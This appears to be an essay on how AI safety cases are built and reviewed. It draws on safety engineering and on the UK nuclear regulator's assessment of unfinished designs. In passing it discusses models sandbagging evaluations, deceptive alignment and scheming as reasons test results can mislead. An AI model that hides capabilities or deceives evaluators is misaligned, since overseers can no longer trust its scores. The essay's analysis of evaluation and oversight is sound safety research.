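| 1 | The model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 points | A sound second trial that finds a rise clearly above 10 points | A regulator that can order a trial; independent researchers after release, though the model may refuse some requests |
| 2 | The tested version was as helpful as any that a novice could obtain | A prompt, tool or modified version that helps clearly more with the exercise | A reviewer with the model and the exercise; the public after release, if the exercise is public |
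| 3 | The tested version did not refuse requests about the exercise | A relevant request that it refuses | The developer, or a reviewer or regulator with access to that version |
| 4 | The section of the trial log on participants' conversations contains no refusals | One refusal in that section | Anyone the developer allows, or has to allow, to read the log |

A full argument would have other branches at the third level, including one about tools and prompts and one about sandbagging.

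Claims further down the table take less work to refute. A second trial needs hundreds of volunteers, while one patient person can check a log. But fewer people can do the easier checks, because the log is kept inside the company. Independent researchers might refute the top claim after the model's release and still never see the log. Breaking a claim down therefore helps reviewers with access more than it helps the public, unless the developer also publishes some of the material at the bottom of the table.

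Refuting the lowest claim also proves less. A single refusal in the log refutes it, but the model could still be below the threshold. If refusals had stopped five of the participants who failed, the developer could count all five as successes and the interval would still end at about 9.6 points. With a sixth, it would end just above 10, and the developer could no longer claim that the model is below the threshold. To work this out, a public reader would only need the developer to also publish the number of affected participants.

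Sometimes an author finds that the evidence doesn't cover a claim at the bottom of the breakdown. SCSC advises looking for more evidence and, if there is none, weakening the claim and then revising every claim above it that depends on it. In the trial, specialists certified the exercise for only one agent, so the developer can't use it to support a claim about biological weapons in general without also arguing that other agents are at least as hard to make.

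### Finding the false claim

Suppose a university team repeats the trial after the model's release and finds a rise of 15 points. If the team made no mistakes, something in the developer's argument is false, but the result doesn't show what. The developer could have miscounted, recruited the wrong participants, used an unsuitable exercise or tested an unhelpful version of the model. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in 1906. A prediction follows from a group of hypotheses together, so when it fails, the experimenter learns only that at least one of them is false.

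With four claims, 15 combinations of errors could explain the university's result. If the developer had published only its top claim, it could choose whichever explanation suited it. With the breakdown, a reviewer can check the claims separately. If outside specialists confirm that the exercise was suitable, 7 combinations remain, and if the recruitment records are also in order, 3 remain.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) breaks down a software test in the same way. The test's results mean little unless the "test oracle" (the means of judging whether an outcome is correct) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. Each of these claims has its own support, so someone who doubts a result knows what to check.

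Breaking a claim down gives a reviewer little help unless the parts have separate evidence. If a developer supports all four claims about its trial with the same internal report, one careless author could have got all four wrong. SCSC allows one item of evidence to support several claims, but a reviewer should then treat those claims as likely to fail together.

### Assurance 2.0's stricter steps

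Most steps in safety cases are inductive, meaning the smaller claims support the larger one without guaranteeing it. In a deductive step, the larger claim must be true whenever the smaller ones are. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". When the smaller claims don't guarantee the larger one, the author has to add what is missing as a side claim.

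SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". That step is valid only if y isn't zero, a condition SCSC doesn't mention. Under Assurance 2.0, the author would have to state the condition and support it.

Safety arguments often depend on lists, and each list needs two side claims: that it is complete, and that what holds for each item also holds for the whole. The second claim can fail when the items interact. For example, two safeguards might each stop 99% of attacks, but they won't stop 99.99% together if the same attacks get past both.

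In the biological trial, the side claim would be that only the figures, the participants, the exercise and the model's version could make the result misleading. This is false, because the trial's length could too. The trial might have lasted a week, whereas a real novice could work with the model for months. Anyone can raise this objection without seeing internal documents. Side claims about completeness are therefore unusually useful to the public, because a reader can refute them by thinking of something the author left out.

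If an author can't complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side claim that amounts to "something missing here" as a reminder. In a finished case, every branch has to end in evidence, a stated assumption, a risk the author accepts, or a reference to another finished case.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, objects that making a step deductive only moves the uncertainty into a premise. An author might argue that the team looked for hazards adequately and managed every hazard it found, so it has managed all hazards. Changing the first premise to "the team has identified all hazards" makes the step deductive, but nobody can be certain of the new premise. Graydon is right that the doubt remains, but an outsider can challenge it more easily in a stated claim than in the inference from one claim to another.

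Bloomfield and Rushby also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this is the difference between the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of producing a reassuring trial result and a dangerous one has a 5% chance. The measure is then about 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. If the tested version often refused to help, a dangerous model might have a 60% chance of the same result, and the measure would fall to 0.2. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, but to make even a rough estimate, a reviewer has to consider how a dangerous model would have done in the trial.

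### Faults in AI safety-case sketches

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares recent sketches of AI safety cases with established practice in safety engineering. It finds an unjustified step in a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The template rests the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

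Their main complaint is that the sketches concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and rely largely on not having found problems with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They want an AI safety case to cover the system's whole life, including its training data, design and what happens after release. They also object to a proposal to write separate cases for different stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

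The sketches also define hazards inconsistently. Some count only harm above a certain size, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once the expected damage exceeds that threshold, and who decides. An author who answers differently in different branches of the argument can leave a danger out of all of them.

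Feakins and colleagues then draw their own argument in GSN. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The argument for controlling them covers development, deployment and the period after deployment, and each claim ends in evidence from published research.

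This structure addresses their complaint about finished models and keeps all the stages in one argument. As they acknowledge, though, it covers only two of many possible hazards, so it can't establish the top claim. The evidence is also about other systems. For example, they cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer of a new model would have to repeat that measurement before using it as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn about a test oracle that engineers had validated on a system's previous version. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that evidence worthless unless the engineers can provide more, because the requirements had since changed slightly.

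### Whether explicit structure helps reviewers

The best evidence that it does comes from Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*. They studied the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Like most such standards, it leaves its argument largely implicit. Graydon wrote the argument out in GSN, looked for faults in it, and then checked which were really in the standard.

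He raised 173 issues and kept 121. In 60 of those, the standard did not require evidence that it needed, in 28 it explained the purpose of the evidence badly, and most of the other 33 were vague wording. One issue that would apply well to an AI safety case is that the standard requires evidence that someone could build the product from the source code under review, but not enough evidence that anyone did. Another issue is that the standard gives "exhaustive" testing as an objective and then explains that the testing it requires is not exhaustive.

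These results are impressive because experts had already reviewed and revised the standard several times, and Graydon, who had no special expertise in security, needed only several weeks. But no second analyst spent the same time studying the standard without a diagram, so careful reading may explain some of the results. Graydon and Kelly say that the study is not a direct comparison with ordinary review.

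Graydon attributes the 52 issues he discarded, 30% of the total, to errors in writing out the argument. A reviewer who has to reconstruct a developer's argument may waste a similar share of their objections on claims the developer never made. Developers can prevent this by writing out their own arguments.

Other evidence is thin. In work for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) surveyed twelve uses of assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases, and methods for evaluating them. Rinehart later reviewed how effective assurance cases are, and one claim he collected was that they organise information better than conventional methods. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) note that this later review relied entirely on interviews and existing literature, very little of which was systematic and empirical. They warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy"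 without better evidence, but add that most other safety methods have the same problem.

Practitioners tend to like structured notations. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of 19 interviewees had used one, and many said it helped them organise information. Four were critical, including one who complained that the notation added unnecessary material to what should be only premises and reasoning.

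There is less support for going further and translating arguments into formal logic. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed this and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He also looked at a study in which two reviewers found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The most common was using the wrong reasons for a claim, followed by ambiguous language, and none was strictly an error of logical form that a computer could catch. Each reviewer missed fallacies that the other found. A developer would probably gain more from a second human reader than from a proof checker.

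### The cost of further detail

If each claim in an argument is supported by four others, the argument contains 85 claims at four levels and 341 at five. To check all 341 in 30 days, the time Anthropic's policy allows for public comments, a reviewer would have to check more than 11 a day. Graydon describes a team that automatically generated safety arguments from mathematical proofs, which break claims down about as finely as possible. The team found the direct conversion "far from satisfactory" because the arguments typically contained too many details.

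Length can also make an argument more persuasive than it should be. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) advise stating each assumption only once, because repetition may give an assessor more confidence than the system justifies. They also cite psychological research in which readers new to a subject did best with fully explicit texts, while knowledgeable readers could benefit from filling in gaps themselves. None of that research tested safety cases. If the findings do apply to them, a level of detail that suits the public may be too much for a specialist.

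The greater danger is that a tree whose every branch ends in evidence looks finished even when its author has forgotten a branch. The Nimrod safety case is the usual warning. Haddon-Cave lists "bureaucratic length" and "a failure to see the wood for the trees" among the faults of the military system that produced it, but length wasn't the main cause. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes a passage in which his inquiry blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Changing the amount of detail wouldn't have corrected that assumption.

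Authors can make an argument easier to check by publishing it in layers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent. A summary gives the main structure, and an appendix adds the evidence, the conditions each step depends on and the reasons for doubt. Hierarchical labels connect each argument to the claim it supports, so a public reader can start with the summary and follow only the branch they doubt.

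Authors can also give the most detail on the claims they are least sure of. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each claim an exaggeratedly precise confidence and then changing the numbers to see which matter most. If the claims are independent and together guarantee the conclusion, multiplying their probabilities gives the confidence in the conclusion. Suppose the developer in the biological trial is 99% sure of its figures, 95% sure of its participants, 90% sure of the exercise and 70% sure that the tested version was as helpful as possible. Its confidence in the conclusion is then only 59%. Removing all doubt about the figures would add less than one percentage point, while raising the 70% to 90% would add 17. A reviewer of that trial should therefore concentrate on refusals, tools and sandbagging, even if the developer has published far more pages about the scores.

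## Claims left undeveloped

Sometimes an author stops breaking a claim down before reaching any evidence. An experiment may be unfinished, another team may be responsible for that part of the argument, or nobody may know how to support the claim yet. The author can mark the claim as undeveloped or write as though nothing were missing.

### The hollow diamond and its relatives

In GSN, a hollow diamond at the bottom of a claim shows that the author has intentionally left it unsupported. SCSC also allows the diamond on a strategy, to mark a line of argument that the author has named but not yet developed. A claim supported in another document isn't undeveloped in this sense, but a reader who can't see that document can't check the claim either.

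An assumption also lacks support, but its author treats it as true. In GSN, it appears as an oval with the letter A, and it applies to the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches it. In one of SCSC's examples, the author argues that a system is safe because the team eliminated every hazard, and assumes that the team identified all credible hazards. If the author had marked that statement with a diamond instead, they would still have to argue for it, so an author who can't support a claim has a motive to call it an assumption.

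Templates contain a different kind of gap. A template might include the claim "{System} can tolerate single component failures", where the author has to replace "{System}" with the name of a real system. SCSC calls such a claim uninstantiated and gives it its own mark. Nobody can check the claim, because it doesn't name a system yet. SCSC normally expects authors to fill in or remove every placeholder before they deliver the final argument.

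Undeveloped claims cause the most trouble when nothing marks them as undeveloped. A strategy should only describe the reasoning, but an author may write "Interlocks used" as a strategy, which is a claim that the machine has interlocks. Since it isn't presented as a claim, nobody supports it, and it remains "undeveloped, and unacknowledged". SCSC's simple test is to delete every strategy and see whether the argument still works. Authors also hide claims in notes about context. SCSC's example is the note "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. That is at least an assumption, and an important one. Most AI developers' reports are in ordinary prose, so a reviewer has to look for such claims in definitions and passing remarks.

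### The Tornado safety case

The British Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), about a Royal Air Force combat aircraft, is a rare public example of an argument with its gaps marked. It became public only through a freedom-of-information request. The requester received a two-page extract about mid-air collisions, complained that it explained nothing about the safety case, and asked for all 175 pages. The Ministry of Defence (2015) then released the document with personal information removed, noting that it was over ten years old and no longer reflected the current safety argument.

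The argument is in an annex, *Tornado Safety Case* (2004). Its top claim is that the ministry's operations of the Tornado are "acceptably safe". Beside the definition of that phrase, the ministry wrote that it was still reviewing its safety targets and needed further work "to define agreed safety targets", so the claim had no agreed meaning. The main report did set an interim limit of 2 aircraft lost per 100,000 flying hours, but only for technical causes. At that rate, the RAF could have lost 24 aircraft in the 1.2 million hours it had flown. Anyone with the accident records could check whether such losses had stayed within the limit.

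Lower down, the ministry claimed that material released from the aircraft did not present a significant risk. It based this partly on an environmental impact assessment marked "[TBD]", which nobody had yet carried out. It gave no argument or evidence for its claim that the infrastructure at air bases supported safe use, and acknowledged this in a note beside the claim. It also claimed that the accident rate was in line with "[defined project] requirements", a placeholder for requirements that did not exist yet. As evidence, it had already written that accident statistics were "[within defined acceptability for Tornado]", although it had no standard to compare them with.

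A second annex, *Summary of ongoing developmental areas* (2004), lists 92 open items, half for the main safety case and half for a supporting one about the conditions under which the aircraft may fly. Each item has the number of the claim it affects, so a reader can go straight from the list to the argument. But the items aren't ranked by importance, so confirming that a leaflet is relevant appears alongside justifying that ground test software is safe. None has a deadline or a consequence. The list can also make a gap look smaller than the argument does. For example, it includes a task to "document findings" of the environmental assessment, which implies that the assessment has already been done.

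The symbols could also mislead a reader. The ministry's key, *Goal Structured Notation (GSN)* (2004), uses "requires instantiation" for a claim that "lacks credible supporting argument or evidence". A reader who applied SCSC's later definitions would mistake these claims, the most serious gaps, for blanks in a template.

Despite the 92 items, the ministry concluded that there was "a valid safety case for the continuing operation" of the Tornado. This conclusion relied heavily on the aircraft's record and on the ministry having found no fundamental weakness. The record was evidence about past accident rates, but it could not make up for the missing definition of safety. It was weaker evidence about the future, because the ministry planned to keep the aircraft in service beyond their original design life of 4,000 flying hours. The Nimrod inquiry later criticised similar confidence in an aircraft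 that had flown for decades. An outsider can still make all these criticisms of the Tornado case from the document alone, because the ministry marked what was missing.

### When the evidence never arrives

An author who can't find the evidence for a claim has to weaken it and then rework the claims above it, as SCSC advises. For example, the Tornado's environmental assessment was missing, and the remaining support was that crews followed the rules for operating the aircraft. The ministry could have claimed that crews followed the rules on releasing material, but not that the material was harmless. The claim above, that the Tornado's risks to the environment were acceptable, would then have needed an exception for released material, as would the next claim up, about the aircraft's interaction with its surroundings. The top claim would have become "acceptably safe, except that we have not assessed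 the harm from material the aircraft releases".

If the ministry had weakened its top claim, a reader who looked only at that claim would have learned of the gap. Instead, the ministry kept the claim at full strength and marked the gap about sixty pages into the annex. But once a claim is weakened to include an exception, its author no longer has to supply the missing evidence. Marking the gap is better when the evidence is on its way, and weakening the claim is better when nobody expects to get it.

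### How much one open claim matters

Suppose a top claim is true exactly when five smaller claims are all true. The developer has shown that four of them each have a 99% probability of being true, and has left the fifth undeveloped. The probability of the top claim could then be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 0 if the fifth claim is false, and 99% if the fifth is certain and the other four can only be false together.

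A reader who wants a guarantee that the top claim is at least 90% likely needs the fifth claim to be at least 94% likely. Each of the four supported claims has a 1% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two of them are false together, so the chance that at least one is false is 4%. The reader can tolerate 10% in total, which leaves 6% for the fifth claim. In general, if the fifth claim has probability *p*, the top claim's probability is at least *p* − 0.04 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 0.99.

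This calculation does not assume that the claims are independent. If they were, the fifth would need a probability of 93.7% instead of 94%, so independence hardly matters here. No amount of writing about the first four claims guarantees anything about the top claim until someone supports the fifth. An outsider can ask the developer whether they are at least 94% sure of the claim they left open, and why.

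In many safety arguments, unlike in this example, the smaller claims are enough to establish the top claim but not necessary for it. The lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit no longer applies, because the top claim could be true for some other reason.

The result is very different if the open claim is one of several alternatives, any of which would establish the top claim. If one alternative has a probability of 99%, the top claim is at least that probable, whether or not the open claim holds. If the best supported alternative reaches only 85%, the open claim needs a probability of 90% to guarantee 90% for the top claim, because both might fail in the same circumstances. If the two were independent, about 33% would be enough, since the chance of both failing would be 15% times 67%, or about 10%. A reviewer should therefore ask what could make the alternatives fail together.

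When an author draws two strategies under one claim in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claim needs both. Readers shouldn't assume that two lines of argument are alternatives just because they appear side by side.

### Open doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, the stricter method from the previous section, handles open claims without numbers. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) classifies each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported. A larger claim counts as true only if all the smaller claims and any side claim are true, so one open claim normally leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one.

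A defeater, or reason to doubt a claim, also leaves that claim unsupported until someone investigates, even if it starts as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". If the doubt is unfounded, the claim is supported again, and the defeater can stay in the document as a comment for later readers. If the doubt is right, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough.

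Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. Its designers have good reasons to think that two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. They can estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, and then decide whether to accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that someone make this decision consciously and record it. They allow missing parts while a developer is still building the case, but call them "catastrophic" in a final evaluation. They also calculate probabilities only for sound cases, so they would not calculate one for the argument with five claims.

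An unsupported claim may still be true. If the top claim is "the system is safe", a lack of support means only that the developer has more work to do. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the claim "the argument establishes that the system is safe" counts as false if it is unsupported. The Ministry of Defence made this second type of claim when it concluded that it had a valid safety case. Under these later rules, that conclusion would count as false whether or not the Tornado was safe.

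A weakness of the method is that it counts assumptions as true and accepted residual risks as resolved doubts. A developer could make an unsupported case count as complete by relabelling its open claims, with no new evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification for each label, and a reviewer with little time should read those justifications first.

### Open claims in AI safety-case sketches

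A safety case for a future AI model has to leave something open. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its sketches would need assumptions about the results of future experiments, and noted that GSN and CAE offer standard ways to set out incomplete arguments. It still wanted detailed sketches, even where the details were guesses, because detail makes holes easier to find.

The clearest example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at GovAI and AISI, which sets out how to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It is the template that Feakins and colleagues criticised for an unjustified step. The argument first lists ways a model could cause harm, such as helping someone with technical skills but no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It then replaces each with tasks that testers can score, such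 as finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system, and reports how the model did. Wherever the template splits a claim into a list, it adds a side claim that the list is complete, but it leaves several of these side claims undeveloped.

| Claim left open | Its status in the template | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified all major areas of risk, and the risks are acceptable when added together | Out of scope | The model could be unsafe even if its cyber risk is acceptable |
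| Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel | Assumption | Nothing, because it can't be false: "novel" here means "not conventional" |
| The tests are adequate if the tasks and the pass mark are adequate | Assumption | A model could fail the tests and still help a real attacker |
| Lack of effort by testers and sandbagging by the model are the only key reasons a score could be too low | Assumption | A model could be more capable than its score suggests |

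The last three claims have the same label but differ greatly in importance. Goemans and colleagues explain why the claim about conventional and novel attacks must be true. They give no evidence for the other two, and the conclusion depends on both.

Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that adding up scores from separate tasks may misrepresent what a model can do in the real world. That problem could remain even if every task and pass mark were well chosen. Low scores could also be misleading, because an attacker might discover a prompting technique after release that was unknown during testing. The score would then be too low even if the testers had worked hard and the model had not deliberately underperformed. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious pass marks to allow for improvements that testers can't see. That is sensible, but a developer would need to argue that the margin is large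 enough.

A member of the public can raise both objections because the template states the assumptions. Goemans and colleagues describe the template as an attempt to make explicit the reasoning developers already use to infer safety from test results. Concluding from a low score in a system card that a model is safe requires the same two assumptions, but readers have to identify them on their own. A general disclaimer, like the one Buhl and colleagues attached to their sketch, doesn't solve this because it applies equally to every claim, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which claims to examine.

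Goemans and colleagues also name several defeaters without answering them. The template deals with novel attacks by having the developer watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. One defeater is that the harm could happen faster than the developer can react. Another is that the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. In Assurance 2.0, either would leave the claim about novel attacks unsupported.

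*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) develops this part of the argument. It applies Assurance 2.0 to the same template and adds the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, which it splits into three smaller claims. An emergency drill that took nine days would refute the claim, and an attack that did its damage in two days would show that seven days is too slow. Readers can also see that the claim can't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take every copy offline.

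An undeveloped claim can become riskier over time even if its wording doesn't change. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. A developer who reused the template in 2026 would need to make that judgement again. For some models, the whole argument no longer works. OpenAI, for example, can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber capabilities after announcing that it has them.

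### What a useful mark contains

Marking the gaps in an argument makes it look less complete, but also makes it much easier to check. In a long argument, a reviewer could spend weeks looking for a gap that the author could have pointed out in a sentence. Marking a gap also prevents a dispute over whether the developer meant to support the claim.

Developers have a reason not to mark gaps in their arguments, since critics will quote them. Marking gaps could also make readers less suspicious of unmarked claims. Reviewers can reduce both problems by treating an unmarked gap as a worse fault than a marked one, and by still checking some of the unmarked claims.

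A hollow diamond shows only where the gap is. To be useful to an outsider, a mark should also explain what is missing, what would close the gap, when the developer expects to close it, and what the developer will do if it can't. The Tornado list usually covers the first of these and sometimes the second. SCSC already asks anyone who publishes a reusable argument pattern to describe the work that remains after someone applies it, so the idea isn't foreign to safety engineers. For the assumption about low scores, a developer might write the following, with invented details:

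> We have not yet shown that our tests brought out the model's full ability. An outside team will spend 300 hours trying to raise the model's scores with methods we did not use. We will publish the result by 1 March. If the team gets any score above the pass mark, or if we miss the date, we will withdraw the claim that the model lacks this capability and apply the safeguards we use for models that have it.

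Even a good result would not prove that no better method exists, but it would be evidence, which the template lacks. A public reader could check on 2 March whether the developer had published a result or withdrawn the claim, but not necessarily whether the safeguards were running. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could find out what the outside team tried and whether 300 hours was a serious effort. Neither could force the developer to keep its word, though a regulator with the power to withhold permission would be better placed to do so.

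## How regulators review unfinished safety cases

Nuclear regulators often review safety cases that can't be finished yet. A company that is still designing a reactor can't test pumps that haven't been made, or describe the ground beneath a power station before a site has been chosen. But if the company waited for all the evidence before seeking a review, it might discover a serious flaw only after it had started to build. Regulators have therefore had to decide which gaps make a review pointless, and what they can conclude despite the others.

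### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. Since 2007, British regulators have also assessed reactor designs before anyone applies to build them, in a process called Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The process is voluntary and its results have no legal force, but a good result gives a company and its investors more confidence that ONR will later permit construction. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the process into three steps, and inspectors go into more detail at each successive step.

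The first step takes about 12 months. ONR and the company agree what the assessment will cover, and the company compares its own documents with ONR's expectations. Before inspectors start to look for gaps, the company has to list the ones it finds and propose how and when it will fill them. ONR publishes the plan.

In the second step, which also takes about 12 months, inspectors look for "showstoppers", problems that could prevent anyone from building the design in Britain. They concentrate on the main claims and on the methods, codes and standards that the company intends to use. They examine the evidence in detail only in the third step, which takes about 24 months. They sample it, mostly in areas where a weakness would be most serious, but also in some less important ones.

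This is roughly the order of SCSC's staged review, with the claims and reasoning first and the evidence last. The main difference is that the company keeps writing while the inspectors read, so it could answer any objection by pointing to a newer version. To prevent this, ONR has the company freeze the design at an agreed date, called the Design Reference Point, and keep the safety case exactly in line with that design. The company can still make changes afterwards, but it must record and classify them, and ONR decides whether to accept significant late ones.

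### Which unfinished cases ONR will review

ONR only carries out an assessment that it considers "meaningful". The company has to supply enough information on every relevant technical topic, and inspectors have to be able to examine it thoroughly. The design also has to be mature enough that ONR is unlikely to become part of the company's design process.

| What the company proposes | Steps | Best possible result |
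|---|---|---|
| A complete, well-developed plant | 1 to 3 | Design Acceptance Confirmation |
| A large, well-developed part of a plant, such as one reactor module without its interactions with other modules | 1 to 3 | GDA statement |
| Large parts of a plant whose design is immature | 1 and 2 | GDA statement |
| A complete plant at the concept stage | 1 and 2 | GDA statement |
| A partial plant that relies on supporting systems left out of the proposal | None | ONR refuses to assess it |
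| A single safety system, such as the control technology | None | ONR refuses to assess it |

ONR will review a plant that is only a concept, but not a detailed design with some systems missing. The concept has to include all significant aspects of safety and security so that inspectors can check whether any of them rules the design out. If the company leaves out a system that the rest of the plant relies on, inspectors can't reach a reasoned judgement, however much detail they have about everything else.

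The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) refuses to assess a safety system on its own because such a proposal lacks the analysis and context needed for a balanced assessment. For example, a system that shuts down a reactor in two seconds may be fast enough for one design but too slow for another. ONR also says it isn't in a position to approve components that companies might use in a range of applications.

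The reactor module is an intermediate case. ONR may agree to take it through all three steps and would then expect full evidence about the module itself. But reviewing the module alone limits what inspectors can conclude, so the company can't get a Design Acceptance Confirmation, the best result, unless ONR also considers how the modules affect one another.

### Sorting the open matters

A Design Acceptance Confirmation means ONR is confident that the design can be built and operated safely and securely on a site with certain assumed characteristics. It is valid for ten years, but the operator still needs a site licence and separate permission to start construction. If ONR is largely satisfied but significant concerns remain, it can issue an interim confirmation instead. If it finds an unacceptable shortfall, it issues neither and publishes its conclusions.

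When the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives a reactor design an interim confirmation, it attaches a list of concerns called Generic Design Assessment (GDA) issues. ONR defines these as significant but resolvable, and it will not consider permitting safety-related construction until they are resolved. The company gets the interim confirmation only if it has a credible plan, with timescales, for resolving each issue.

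Assessment Findings are less serious. ONR records one when the general case is good enough but needs more evidence later, for at least one of six reasons. The evidence may depend on a choice that only the future operator can make about the design, the plant's operation or the organisation. It may also depend on a particular site, on a plant under construction or in its first tests, or on more design detail than anyone could reasonably expect at this stage. The operator then has to resolve the finding during detailed design, procurement, construction or testing.

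Suppose a company hasn't measured how its cooling pumps vibrate once installed. Nobody can do that before the plant is built, so the gap could be an Assessment Finding. If the company also lacks a convincing calculation that the pumps can deliver enough water, ONR would probably treat that gap as a GDA issue or something worse, because the company could do the calculation now. GSN would mark both claims with the same hollow diamond. ONR's labels are more useful because they depend on why the evidence is missing, and they specify who has to supply it and what can't happen until it is supplied.

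When a company stops after two steps of a design review by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspectors haven't yet examined the evidence in detail. ONR therefore records a potential shortfall as a Regulatory Observation, or as a Regulatory Issue if it is serious and could prevent acceptance of the design. The company can propose a plan for resolving each one. If it doesn't, ONR writes in its final statement that the two sides have reached no agreement.

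### The Rolls-Royce reactor

Rolls-Royce SMR's small reactor, which would be built mostly in factories and assembled on site, was the first design to go through the three-step process. ONR's *Step 2 summary* (2024) describes 16 months of work on 21 technical topics. Inspectors held more than 250 meetings and other exchanges with the company and sampled more than 900 submissions. The company froze the design in December 2023, about eight months after Step 2 began.

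ONR found no Regulatory Issues and made two Regulatory Observations, one about the development of the safety case and one about the analysis of accident probabilities. It was satisfied with the company's approach to making risks as low as reasonably practicable, the British legal test, but said it could not judge whether the design passed that test until the design and the safety case were more mature. The company still had to submit more than 1,000 documents in the third step.

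ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Fuel and Core* (2024) focused on what was new in the Rolls-Royce design compared with larger reactors of the same type. Operators of those larger reactors usually dissolve boron in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The Rolls-Royce design uses control rods alone, with 89 control rod assemblies for 121 fuel assemblies. It also uses potassium hydroxide instead of lithium hydroxide to keep the water alkaline, which the company expects to reduce corrosion.

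ONR's inspector listed four areas that were less mature than the rest of the case. For corrosion and deposits on the fuel, the company had only a proof of concept. It had not shown that power in the core would stay even enough throughout the fuel's life, although the inspector accepted that the right sequence of control rod movements could reduce the peaks. The requirements for varying the reactor's output to follow demand were still largely unset, and the company had only assumed how well detectors outside the core would perform during fuel loading. It also hadn't yet submitted information on manufacturing tolerances and operating procedures. The inspector considered this acceptable in the second step but not in the third.

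The inspector's overall conclusion is that, "based on my assessment to date", there were no identified "fundamental safety shortfalls" that could stop ONR from permitting construction, "subject to the provision and assessment of suitable and sufficient supporting evidence". This judgement covers only what the inspector had assessed by then, and the word "fundamental" allows for smaller faults. The company can't meet the condition just by sending more documents, because ONR also has to assess them.

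The inspector's conclusion that it found no fundamental problems is nevertheless hard to refute. If someone later found a fatal flaw in the design, it would still be true that the inspector had not identified one in 2024. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this is a measured claim about what the review found, not the more useful claim that the design has no such flaw. Its value depends on how thoroughly the inspector looked. Readers can judge this because the report names the standards, the documents and the areas that the inspector chose to examine. Without that information, they could not tell whether the conclusion came from a 16-month review or a brief reading.

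### What happened after Step 2

When the second step ended in July 2024, ONR expected the whole assessment to finish in December 2026. In July 2026, the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) reported that the design was still in the third step and that a public consultation would begin in February 2027, two months after the expected finish. According to ONR's *Regulatory observations and resolution plans*, the company has resolved both observations from the second step, but ONR has since made many more, numbered up to 21 by June 2026.

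The twenty-first, in ONR's *Strategy for the radiological protection aspects of the E3S case* (2026), concerns the claim that the design keeps people's exposure to radiation as low as reasonably practicable. ("E3S" is the company's name for its combined environment, safety, security and safeguards case.) The company had supplied several analyses, including estimates of workers' radiation doses during maintenance. The inspector found that the company had not connected these analyses to its claims or explained how they supported the claims, so it was unclear what the company was arguing or how complete the argument was. Several assertions also depended on unstated assumptions.

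The third fault is the most relevant to an argument with open claims. The company relied heavily on information it would provide later, without explaining whether that information would be enough. An author can't know in advance what future evidence will show, but once they have planned the work, they can explain whether a good result would establish the claim. In its reply, the company has to systematically identify the gaps in its claims, arguments and evidence and specify the work that would close them.

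The 2026 observation is consistent with ONR's 2024 conclusion about the design, since the inspector did not find that workers would receive too much radiation. But ONR had also judged in 2024 that the company had credible plans to complete its case in time. In 2026, the inspector had no confidence that the company would produce "a coherent, integrated and suitable case" for radiological protection on schedule. A reviewer who accepts a gap because the author has promised to fill it is predicting what the author will do as well as judging the design. Such predictions can fail even after 900 submissions, so a reviewer should state them separately.

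### A review that stops after two steps

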